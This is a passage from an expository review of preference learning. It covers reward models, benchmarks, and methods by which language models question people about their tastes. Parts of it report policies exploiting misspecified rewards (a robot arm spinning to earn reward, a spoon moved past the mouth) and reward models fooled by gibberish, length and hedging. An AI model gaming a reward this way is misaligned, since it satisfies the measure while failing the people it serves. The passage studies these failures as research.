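In practice, a choice between two options carries much less than the maximum of one bit of information. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair has a right answer and each labeller finds it independently, then each is right about 84% of the time, and one answer carries about 0.36 bits. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic. None reached 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure of discrimination on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

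A reward model's accuracy improves slowly with more data. If each doubling adds 1.1 points, a 5-point improvement takes about 23 times as many comparisons. A general assistant's reward model also has to score responses to almost any request, so its comparisons must cover programming, medical questions, poems and much else. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the labellers produced far more comparisons than the number of responses they read.

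### One reward for a crowd, or one for each person

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward function on the pooled answers of about 40 contractors, whom it had screened and given detailed instructions. The function therefore describes what that group preferred when following those instructions, and it treats every disagreement between the contractors as noise.

Some disagreements are differences in taste. Suppose 70% of a newspaper's readers have our reader's weights, +2 for science and −1 for politics, and the other 30% have the reverse. Majority readers pick a science article over a politics article with probability 0.95, and minority readers do so with probability 0.05, so overall readers pick science 68% of the time. A model that gives everyone the same reward will fit this with a difference of 0.76 in favour of science. No reader has that mild preference, since the true difference is 3 for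 most readers and −3 for the rest. If the two groups were equally large, the fitted difference would be zero and everyone would appear indifferent.

Developers can recover individuals if the data record who made each choice. They keep the shared network but give each person u her own final weights:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · h(x, y)

This alone would leave thousands of numbers to infer for each person. A common remedy is to assume that people's tastes are mixtures of a few shared patterns:

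w_u = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

Training fits the network and the patterns v₁ to vₖ to everybody's choices. For a new user, only the amounts a₁ to aₖ are unknown. With five patterns, a program has five numbers to estimate, just as it did for the passenger with five driving features. It can again keep a posterior over the unknown numbers and ask questions with high expected information gain.

In the newspaper example, a few answers might be enough. Before a new reader makes any choice, the probability that she belongs to the minority is 0.30. If she picks politics over science once, it rises to 0.90, and if she does so again, to 0.99. Real tastes are less clear-cut, and if no mixture of the patterns matches a reader's taste, the model can only approximate it with the nearest mixture, however many questions she answers.

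Another design keeps the weights unchanged and adds a description of the user, or some of her earlier choices, to the prompt. The network can then compute a different h for each person, if its training data included enough people for it to learn how this information relates to preferences.

### How developers build and test them now

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and focused on the data. They gathered 40 million comparisons, mostly from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

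People checked only a small part of the data. Before judging a pair, they had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. Language models then labelled many more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. After each round, the researchers tested the current reward model on the human-checked pairs and fetched more data similar to the pairs it did worse on. They fetched eight similar pairs for each pair it ranked wrongly, and one for a pair it ranked correctly with a probability of 0.9. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. They filtered the remaining tens of millions automatically, keeping pairs whose recorded choice agreed with the reward model and asking language models to judge most of the others.

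The human checks helped most. In a test on a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model, but about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

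Researchers compare reward models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with responses of known quality. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, has become a poor guide. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores produced worse language models when developers used them for training. Some reward models' training data also overlapped with RewardBench, and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from an earlier dataset for that reason.

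*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Five of its six parts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. In these, a model has to give its highest reward to the one correct response among four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth part asks questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The model should give every right answer a higher reward than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right answers.

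An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model leads the table in *RewardBench 2* with 84.1 but scores only 66.3 on precise instructions. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) got it to score nonsense above good answers. Researchers still used it as the standard of comparison in 2026. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a version of it first on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can judge content when style favors the worse answer. These rankings exclude any reward models that companies keep private.

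RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model will work for some uses better than for others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other tests, and the quality of the picks correlated strongly with RewardBench 2 scores (0.87). They then used 17 reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Very low scores predicted poor results, but reward models with scores from about 50 to 68 worked about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring reward models helped little because they were built from a different pretrained or fine-tuned model than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own model rather than use the top reward model directly.

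### Reward models that reason before scoring

A standard reward model has to judge a proof or a program in one pass through the network. Developers can instead keep the language model's ability to write, and have it set out an analysis of the responses before it gives a score or names the better one. To train it, they can use reinforcement learning and reward analyses that end in the same verdict as the human label. Some systems also write a list of criteria, or rubric, and check each response against it. *Skill-RM* (2026) gives these scores:

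| Model | How it judges | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Single number | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| INF-ORM (70B) | Single number | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| RRM (32B) | Reasons first | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| RM-R1 (32B) | Reasons first | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| Auto-Rubric (32B) | Uses a rubric | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |

JudgeBench contains difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The models in the table differ in size and training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Varying how long one model reasons is a fairer test. Liu and colleagues report that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, scored 74.8 on JudgeBench at low effort, 81.9 at medium and 86.2 at high. At high effort it judged every programming pair correctly, while the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model got 78.6%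 right. On knowledge questions the Skywork model scored higher, 76.6 to 67.5. Reasoning seems to help most when a judge can check an answer step by step, and less when the judgment depends on knowing a fact.

Rubrics have similar strengths and weaknesses. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a rubric-based judge that scored 81.9 on the precise instructions in RewardBench 2, compared with 64.1 for a Skywork model. On safety, the judge scored only 72.4 and the Skywork model scored 96.7. It is easier to write a checklist item for a precise instruction than for whether to refuse a doubtful request.

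Writing out the analysis makes each judgement much slower and uses more computation, which matters when training a language model requires millions of judgements. Repeating the analysis and taking a majority vote uses even more computation, often for a small gain. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, taking 32 votes raised the accuracy of J1, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning judge, from 72.9% to 73.7% on one set of questions with verifiable answers.

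### What an ensemble adds

A single reward model outputs a reward but no measure of how reliable that reward is. An ensemble is a group of reward models that a developer trains separately, on different samples of the data or from different random starting points. Suppose three of them give one article rewards of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another article 4, −1 and 3. Both articles average 2, but the models disagree widely about the second, so the training data evidently didn't determine how to score articles like it.

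Christiano and colleagues used three networks. They put the outputs on a common scale, averaged them to get the reward, and showed people the clips on which the networks disagreed most. Disagreement is a substitute for expected information gain that takes less computation, but on some tasks choosing clips this way did worse than choosing them at random.

Training, storing and running three networks takes about three times as much computation and memory as one. An ensemble of three 8-billion-parameter models, for example, has 24 billion parameters. Developers can avoid the extra computation at run time by averaging the parameters of several trained networks into one, but they then can't use disagreement between the networks as a warning. Oprea and Bâra conclude from earlier studies that both approaches make rewards more reliable on unfamiliar inputs, though some errors remain.

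The members of an ensemble can also all make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, so averaging them would preserve many of their common errors. Some developers train several sets of final weights on one shared network because this costs little more than training a single model. But if the network's list h leaves out something a person cares about, every member leaves it out too.

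## How do language models question people about what they want?

When asked, the news reader can describe in one sentence a taste that a reward model would need many paired choices to learn. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model ask the questions, a method they call generative active task elicitation (GATE).

With GATE, a person answers questions in her own words, and the questions adapt to her answers. Earlier methods offered these two features separately. A person who writes a description of her tastes can say anything she likes, but if she writes that she enjoys articles about tennis, nobody asks whether she follows the professional circuit or wants to improve her own serve. In active learning, a program picks each question based on her earlier answers, but she can usually respond only by labelling examples.

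### One prompt asks and another predicts

The developer writes two prompts. The questioning prompt contains a description of the task (for example, finding out which topics a person wants to read about online), the conversation so far, and an instruction to ask the question that would reveal the most new information. In the article example, it also includes instructions to aim for breadth and never to assume that an answer is complete. The language model writes one question and the person replies. The program adds both to the conversation and sends the updated prompt to the model again. No parameters change, and nobody calculates a posterior or an expected information gain to check that the question is informative.

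When the time is up, the program uses the prediction prompt to ask the model for the probability, between 0 and 1, that this person would want to read a new article. The prompt contains the whole transcript and that one article, and the program repeats the process for each new article. Li and colleagues first asked for a yes or no, but GPT-4, the OpenAI model they used for both prompts, tended to give the same answer for every item in the test.

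So there are no weights for this reader and no network trained on her choices. The reward of article A is whatever number the language model computes from the transcript and the article:

r(A) = f(transcript, A)

Here f is the language model. The transcript, which may be less than a page long, holds everything specific to the reader. The rest comes from what the language model learned about people and articles in pretraining. If she says she likes physics and never mentions gardening, a weighted sum with no gardening feature gives a gardening article 0, but the language model estimates her interest from what she did say. Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (2025) also builds a personal reward model, using a conversation designed to make the person reflect on what she wants.

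The reward function consists of the language model and the transcript of its exchange with a person, so replacing the model changes the function even if the person has said nothing new. Li and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 and warn that companies withdraw such versions from time to time. If that happens, a developer could give the old transcripts to a newer model but would have to check the predictions again.

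In GATE, the language model can ask three kinds of questions. It can invent an example and ask about it, such as whether the reader would be interested in an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine". It can ask a more general yes-or-no question, such as whether she enjoys articles about health and wellness. Or it can ask an open-ended question, such as which hobbies she enjoys and why. Invented examples are concrete and may raise cases she hadn't considered. Her answer to an open-ended question can cover many more of her preferences, but the question may be too broad to answer well.

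In all three cases people may add as much detail as they like. One participant, asked whether they enjoyed reading about politics and current events, replied that they try to avoid politics but sometimes read political articles. If the program can make use of the wording, a reply like this can yield more than one bit of information, which is the most that a choice between two drives can yield.

### The 2023 study

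Li and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and recruited 388 people. Each person had five minutes to convey their preferences in one of three domains: which online articles they would read, when (if ever) it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of characters look like valid email addresses. They then judged a set of test items, and GPT-4 predicted those judgments from what they had said.

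Some participants in each domain wrote a short description instead of answering questions. In the article domain, two more groups said whether they would read real news articles. One group saw articles picked at random, and the other saw articles picked in turn from 15 clusters to cover a wide range.

The score was the probability that GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual verdict. If GPT-4 gave a probability of 0.8 that the person wanted an article, the score was 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't. The researchers subtracted the score GPT-4 achieved without information about the person, so a positive number means that the five minutes helped. They also measured the area under the curve of improvement over the five minutes, which gives more credit to earlier gains. Suppose two methods both end with an improvement of 0.10, but one rises steadily to that level in the first minute and stays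 there, while the other rises steadily over all five. Their final scores are equal, but the areas are 0.45 and 0.25.

GATE did better than written descriptions in 6 of 10 settings on the final score and in 7 of 10 on the time-weighted score. Three kinds of question in three domains would make nine settings, and Li and colleagues don't explain the tenth. Yes-or-no questions had the best record, beating written descriptions in every domain, though the difference was not statistically significant in the loaf-of-bread domain. For articles, open-ended questions did significantly better than having people label real articles.

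The evidence that questioning helps at all is also uneven. For articles and the bread, all three kinds of question led to significantly better predictions than having no information, but for email addresses only the invented examples did. Written descriptions of email rules made the predictions slightly worse than having no information, perhaps partly because some participants stated rules and then ignored them. The improvements were smaller and noisier under ROC-AUC, which measures whether predictions are in the right order and ignores the exact probabilities.

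Each combination of method and domain had only 19 to 31 participants, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. All participants spoke English and lived in the United States. They generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding. The questions also don't seem to have changed their minds, since people who had talked to GPT-4 said yes to the test items about as often as people who had written descriptions.

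This result is from 2023 and concerns a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and Li and colleagues suggested that larger models might ask better questions. The result is still valuable because it comes from real people, whereas most later studies use language models to play the users. Li and colleagues also tested simulated users by giving GPT-4 short descriptions of imaginary people and having it answer as each of them would. The methods that did well with these simulated users also tended to do well with real people when the topic was articles or email addresses, but not when it was the ethics of stealing bread.

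### Choosing questions by information gain

A language model told to ask the most informative question may not ask it. Suppose a shopper wants one of ten bottles of hair-growth oil. A salesman might naturally start by asking whether she is worried about thinning hair, but she would give the same answer whichever bottle she wants. Piriyakulkij and colleagues therefore have the language model write several questions and a program choose one.

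Their program starts by giving each of the ten products a probability of 0.1. GPT-4 proposes eight yes-or-no questions. For every product, question and possible answer, it then outputs 1 if the answer is consistent with the product's description and 0 if it isn't. The program uses these numbers to calculate how much uncertainty each question would leave on average, and asks the one that would leave the least. After the shopper answers, the program sets the probability of every product inconsistent with her answer to zero and divides the probability equally among the rest.

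With ten equally probable products, the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A yes-or-no question yields 1 bit if five products fit each answer. If only one product fits a "yes", the question yields 0.47 bits on average, because the answer will probably be "no" and eliminate only that product. The best question therefore divides the remaining products most evenly.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the method on 150 shopping tasks, each with ten real products of the same type, such as phone cases or HDMI cables. GPT-4 also played the shopper, using a description of the product the shopper wanted. From the second question on, the method found the product more often than GPT-4 did, whether GPT-4 was simply told to act as a seller or was instructed to think before each question. The method did better with three questions than either alternative did with four. It also did better when the researchers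 gave partial credit for a similar product, although it assumed that only one product had any value to the shopper.

The assumption that each product determines the answer is harder to defend. A description of an HDMI cable settles whether it is two metres long, but knowing that somebody likes physics doesn't settle whether she will say yes to an article about the history of telescopes. A program that makes this assumption can't distinguish an answer that is hard to predict because it lacks information about her tastes from one that would be hard to predict even with that information. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that is meant to learn somebody's taste in films and asks about her favourite ice cream. The program can't predict her answer, so the question looks excellent, but the answer won't help it to recommend a film. Volume removal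 had a similar fault in the driving experiments.

Their remedy is the expected information gain from those experiments, H(average p) − average of H(p), with probabilities supplied by a language model. (BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing what to measure next.) The program goes through five steps for each question:

1. The language model writes a varied list of hypotheses about what the person wants, and the program discards those that conflict with her earlier answers.
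2. The language model writes a list of candidate questions with a fixed set of possible answers.
3. For each question and each hypothesis, the program reads off the probability that the language model gives to each answer.
4. The program calculates the expected information gain of every question and asks the one with the highest.
5. It adds the question and answer to the transcript and starts again.

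Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the game of 20 Questions, in which a player asks up to 20 questions to identify something. The player already knows that the target is a man born in the 20th century, and the hypotheses include Barack Obama, Elvis Presley and the street artist Banksy.

| Candidate question | Uncertainty about the answer | Average uncertainty if the person were known | Expected information gain |
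|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The question about heavy metal is almost as hard to predict as the one about Europe, so a program that used only the first column would rate them nearly equal. But the language model couldn't predict the answer about heavy metal even if it were told that the man was Obama, and subtracting the second column accounts for this. The subtraction needs no extra calls to the model, because both columns use the same probabilities.

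### Why the program has to check the hypotheses

The list of hypotheses serves as the posterior, but language models are bad at producing such a list unaided. When Choudhury and colleagues drew 200 guesses independently, most named one of a few famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh. Guesses can also contradict the transcript. In one case, the transcript established that the person was male and often associated with civil rights, but the 15 suggestions from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks.

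To avoid a narrow range of hypotheses, BED-LLM has the language model write them together as one varied list. To remove contradictions, it then estimates how probable each recorded answer would be if a given hypothesis were true, and discards any hypothesis that gives a recorded answer a probability below 0.2. It gives the remaining hypotheses equal probability and keeps them for the next question.

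This is a compromise between two ways of learning from answers. Full Bayesian updating worked for the three candidate readers, but with a huge range of hypotheses it would need too many calls to the language model. GATE relies entirely on the language model's reading of the transcript, which takes little computation but allows the Rosa Parks problem to recur.

A program can measure uncertainty about a person's possible answers or about the hypotheses describing what they want. For the passenger with three possible sets of weights, we got 0.32 bits either way. With a language model the two calculations can disagree, because its probabilities for answers given a hypothesis need not fit with its probabilities for hypotheses given an answer. Choudhury and colleagues recommend measuring whichever is simpler. If each hypothesis is a paragraph about somebody's taste in films, two paragraphs can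 describe the same taste in different words, so a language model may spread its probability over many paragraphs without being uncertain about the taste. The answers to a multiple-choice question are simpler to measure, because there are just five letters and the program can read the probability of each one directly.

### How much the arithmetic helps

Choudhury and colleagues played 20 Questions with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things as targets. One language model asked the questions and another answered them. The questioner never saw the list of targets. These are the percentages of targets that GPT-4o identified:

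| How the question was chosen | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes one question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| The model reasons first, then writes one | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Most even split of the hypotheses | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| The model picks from BED-LLM's candidates | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| BED-LLM without the check for contradictions | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |

The even split corresponds to the method of Piriyakulkij and colleagues, with BED-LLM's check for contradictions added. Across six language models, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over telling the model to ask. In the fourth row, the model chose from the same candidate questions as BED-LLM but picked worse ones. Without the check for contradictions, GPT-4o did worse on animals and things than when it just wrote a question.

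BED-LLM is slower than direct questioning. With Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, it took about two and a half hours to play all 100 animal games, compared with 26 minutes for direct questioning. Measuring uncertainty over hypotheses instead of answers took more than 41 hours and led to fewer correct guesses.

Tastes are vaguer than the identity of an animal, so the researchers also ran a test closer to preference elicitation. They took the film ratings of 200 real people and had OpenAI's o3 turn each set into a paragraph about that person's taste. A language model given one of these paragraphs played the user. The questioner could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with a "none of the above" option, and after each answer it recommended ten films, which the simulated user rated from 1 to 5.

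BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those of a model that simply wrote its own questions, but the advantage was smaller than in 20 Questions. Choosing the questions with the least predictable answers, without the subtraction, did no better than direct questioning. BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user came from different model families. That is encouraging, since a real person won't answer as the questioner's own model predicts. But the same language model played both the user and the judge, so we don't know how many real filmgoers would notice the difference.

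Handa and colleagues avoid the difficulty of getting probabilities from a language model in another way, by having it write features for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

### Training a better questioner

The methods so far leave the language model's parameters unchanged. Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. This training happens once and replaces comparing candidates before every question. *STaR-GATE* (2024) builds on GATE by fine-tuning on successful conversations, according to Choudhury and colleagues. They also describe work by Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024), who trained a model to produce the questions with the least predictable answers. A model trained this way could learn to ask irrelevant questions, such as one about ice cream, because their answers are hard to predict.

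*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make training examples without any conversations. The method is based on image generators that learn by adding noise to pictures and then practising removing it. It starts with a complete description of somebody's taste in films and removes parts of it.

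One profile describes a person who likes action, adventure, fantasy and comedy, prefers silly humour, enjoys films by Steven Spielberg, Michael Bay and Ron Howard, and has limited interest in animated musical dramas. Google's large language model Gemini 2.0 sorts these facts from general to specific and writes a question that would reveal each one. The program then deletes the most specific fact, about animated musicals, and stores the remaining profile with the question that would recover that fact. It does the same for the directors, then the humour, and so on until the profile is empty. The last question it stores is which genres the person likes.

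Each stored pair shows which question to ask, given what is already known about a person. The researchers used these pairs to fine-tune Gemma, a much smaller Google model with 7 billion parameters. In use, Gemma works in the opposite order, starting with an empty profile and asking about broad matters such as genre and era before moving to details such as special effects. Montazeralghaem and colleagues call these funnel questions.

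In tests, the questioner asked at most ten questions of a simulated user, which could see the full profile and had to answer from it. ROUGE and BLEU then measured how far the wording of the profile assembled by the questioner overlapped with that of the true one. Identical texts score 1 on both measures. Fine-tuning raised the ROUGE score from 0.40 to 0.68 and the BLEU score from 0.28 to 0.49.

Both comparisons used the same simulated user, so the improvement comes from the questions. However, the scores also rose when the researchers fine-tuned the simulated user, because it then found more of the answers in the profile. Real people don't have a profile to look things up in. A high score also means only that the questioner recovered the facts in the profile, in similar words, whether or not those facts help predict which film the person will choose. A GATE-style test on held-out choices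 would be more convincing.

Before fine-tuning, Gemma did worse when its record of the conversation included the questions as well as the answers. It stopped repeating itself, but the new questions weren't useful. After fine-tuning, it did better with the full record.

### When asking makes the answer worse

A system may ask good questions and still make poor use of the replies. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than mid-2025. The models had to solve problems from ten existing tests, in subjects from competition mathematics to social reasoning, and explain each answer in a way that suited a particular person.

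The people questioned were 100 simulated users, each with a personality and a level of expertise. For each problem, a language model decided which attributes of an explanation mattered to each user. A patient with a medical question might want empathy and plain language, while a student with the same question might want the technical terms. The users answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. There were 10,000 combinations of user and problem.

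To score an explanation, a language model graded it on each relevant attribute, and the program took a weighted sum:

alignment = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

Here g is the grade for an attribute, up to 5, and w is how much the user cares about that attribute. The weights add up to 1. If a patient gives empathy a weight of 0.7 and plain language 0.3, an explanation graded 4 for empathy and 2 for plain language scores 3.4. The hidden reward is a weighted sum of named features, and the model has to discover it by asking questions.

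Each language model answered the problems under three conditions: with no information about the user, after asking up to five questions, and with the user's full list of preferences provided at the start. The researchers scored the result of asking on a scale where 0 is the alignment score with no information and 100 is the alignment score with full information. If those alignment scores are 3.0 and 4.0, a 3.4 after asking counts as 40 and a 2.8 counts as −20.

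Across 21 models and ten tests, 61 of the 210 averages (29%) were negative, meaning that the explanations suited users less well, on average, after the model had asked about their preferences than when it had asked nothing. OpenAI's o3 averaged −50.4 on a logic test. The highest average was 40.3, less than half the improvement that full information would have brought. Five models, including Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini, had positive averages on all ten tests. Newer or stronger models weren't reliably better at questioning. Asking questions improved the explanations from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on every test, but worsened those from the later Gemini 2.5 Flash on five.

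Li, Bose and colleagues attribute much of the harm to overcorrection, in which a model asks one question, learns one thing about the user, and then changes parts of the explanation that were already fine. The models could ask five questions but asked only about 1.5 on average, and those that asked more tended to do better (correlation 0.445).

In a further experiment, the researchers fixed the number of questions at two, four or eight. Asking more questions improved the explanations in social reasoning but made them worse in mathematics and science. The correlation between more questions and better results may therefore be partly due to which models asked more questions, and in which subjects.

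The models also solved fewer problems when they had to tailor the explanation to a particular person. Their accuracy was 65.2% with no information about the person, 61.8% with the full list of preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask. Two thirds of the loss therefore occurred even when the models were given the preferences. Li, Bose and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems makes models rely on a few familiar lines of reasoning, so they do worse when, for example, a beginner needs a solution without calculus. They didn't test this directly.

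Some of the measured harm could come from the test itself. Language models wrote the users, the preferences and the grading criteria. Three human annotators checked which attributes were relevant in 20 of the scenarios, and the researchers report 61.5% accuracy against the annotators' majority vote. Half the attributes were relevant, so guessing would score about 50%. If the hidden preferences are partly arbitrary, a sensible question may fail to uncover them.

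These results are still compatible with those of the GATE study. GATE's prediction prompt only had to estimate whether a person would say yes to an article someone else had written. The models in *PrefDisco* had to solve the problem and also use a few short replies to write a new explanation. A model that could predict which of two explanations a patient would prefer might still be unable to write the better one.

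## Which methods overfit, and how can one tell?

A method that is too flexible can infer the wrong reward function because it has enough parameters to fit accidents in a person's answers, such as slips. One that is too rigid can also get it wrong, because it can't represent some of her preferences.

Suppose the news reader picks between articles by tossing a coin, so her answers contain nothing to learn. A method with ten feature weights can still fit her first 10 answers perfectly. It has an even chance of fitting 20 answers and about a 1 in 200,000 chance of fitting 50, assuming that the features vary freely from pair to pair. So if ten weights fit 50 answers, there is probably a real pattern. In a reward model whose list h has 4,000 entries, the final weights alone can fit any 4,000 answers, and training usually adjusts the rest of the network too. A perfect fit to 50 answers is therefore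 no evidence that the reward model has learned anything.

A model with only ten weights is more likely to fail because it lacks a feature that matters than because it overfits. Suppose a reader's reward is +2 for a science article and −3 for a long one, but length isn't among the ten features. She compares science articles with others. Exactly one article in each pair is long, and half the time it is the science article. She picks the science article 27% of the time when it is long and 99% of the time when it is short, or 63% overall. Without a length feature, the best the model can do is predict that she will always pick science. It will be right on about 63% of pairs, whether it learns from 50 comparisons or 50,000. Adding a weight for length would raise its accuracy to 86%.

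The usual check is to compare accuracy on the training pairs with accuracy on held-out pairs. If a method gets 99% of the training pairs right but 60% of the held-out pairs, it has fitted noise. If it gets 63% of both, either a feature is missing or the reader is inconsistent, and asking some questions twice can show which. The reader who dislikes long articles would give the same answer twice about 80% of the time, whereas someone who simply picked science with probability 0.63 would repeat an answer 53% of the time.

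### High test accuracy and useless behaviour

A neural reward model can pass the usual check and still be badly wrong. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for simulated robots whose true rewards they knew. They recorded 324 trajectories, from expert to random, and labelled every possible pair according to the true reward, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They tested each reward model on pairs from 60 other trajectories, then used it to train a policy:

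| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Policy's success with the learned reward | Policy's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Too many parameters cannot be the whole explanation. The reward network for the reaching task had about 10,000 parameters, or one for every five comparisons, the same ratio as ten weights and 50 answers. It was also slightly more accurate on held-out pairs than on its training pairs. The policy also succeeded in finding the behaviour that the network rewarded. The arm folded up and spun very fast, and the network gave this an average reward of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for a policy that had learned to reach the target.

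The feeding task shows how this can happen. In most of the recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from in front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the size of the difference. Both shrink as the spoon approaches from in front, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The held-out trajectories also mostly approached from in front, so they were unlikely to expose the mistake.

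More data raised success on the feeding task from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set. Success on the scratching task never rose above 1.3%. In one experiment, a larger network was closer to the true reward on trajectories like those used for training, but further from it on those the policy produced.

Tien and colleagues also varied the information that the network received. Removing inputs that had no bearing on the true reward, such as the speed of the arm's joints, greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input did affect the true reward. When the researchers hid the information about the food, feeding success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A policy trained on the true reward managed 99% with the same information hidden. A feature chosen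 by hand can correct a failure that more data does not. For scratching, success improved greatly once the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched. The network could have computed this from its existing inputs, but had not learned to do so from 52,326 comparisons.

Small amounts of noise in the answers also made the policies much worse, even though test accuracy stayed high. The noise came from a simulated person who chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and contradicted the true reward in fewer than 3% of pairs.

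These were small networks with no pretraining, and simulated people supplied all the preferences. One exception was a running robot whose true reward depended almost entirely on its forward speed. With 7,140 or more comparisons, the network learned roughly the right reward. So the risk seems greater when the true reward combines several things.

### Length and style

Text contains many shortcuts of this kind that a reward model can learn. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists four that a program can count: characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the markers for bold type.

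In the human data, the link between length and preference can be slight. Oprea and Bâra found that the preferred replies in Anthropic's comparisons averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. The link is stronger in the scores of reward models. *PIKA* (2025) reports an analysis of 5,000 prompts, each with five candidate responses. The longest response won 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and length had a correlation of 0.31 with reward, which means it accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. But longer responses may also be better, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the reward is for length itself.

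In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models for length bias by lengthening solutions without changing their answers. For each school mathematics question in a set, they had a language model write a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words before padding and 477 after. A reward model without length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

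Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, and all of them failed. The oldest, a DeBERTa model, did no better than chance on solutions of normal length but usually chose correctly when the correct solution was padded. Several newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and the researchers think this may have overcorrected.

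The researchers also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When the correct answer began this way, the five models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five also gave higher rewards to wrong answers stated plainly than to the same wrong answers with the hedge. One of the five ranks first on RewardBench 2, so a high benchmark score does not rule out such biases.

Their remedy needs no retraining. Fein and colleagues averaged h, the network's list of numbers for a response, over hedged answers and over plain ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction p. They then removed that direction from every new response:

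h′ = h − (p · h) p

The reward is then w · h′ instead of w · h. This change reduced the biases related to length, hedging and answer order without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It worked less well for flattery and the writing styles of particular language models, neither of which a single direction captures.

Removing one shortcut can also push a policy towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed without the penalty, so the penalty was the cause.

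Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful bias correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true reward. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none included the evidence needed to distinguish these cases. They recommend using the corrected reward to select or train on new responses, starting from at least two language models, and measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the results.

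### Compositional preference models

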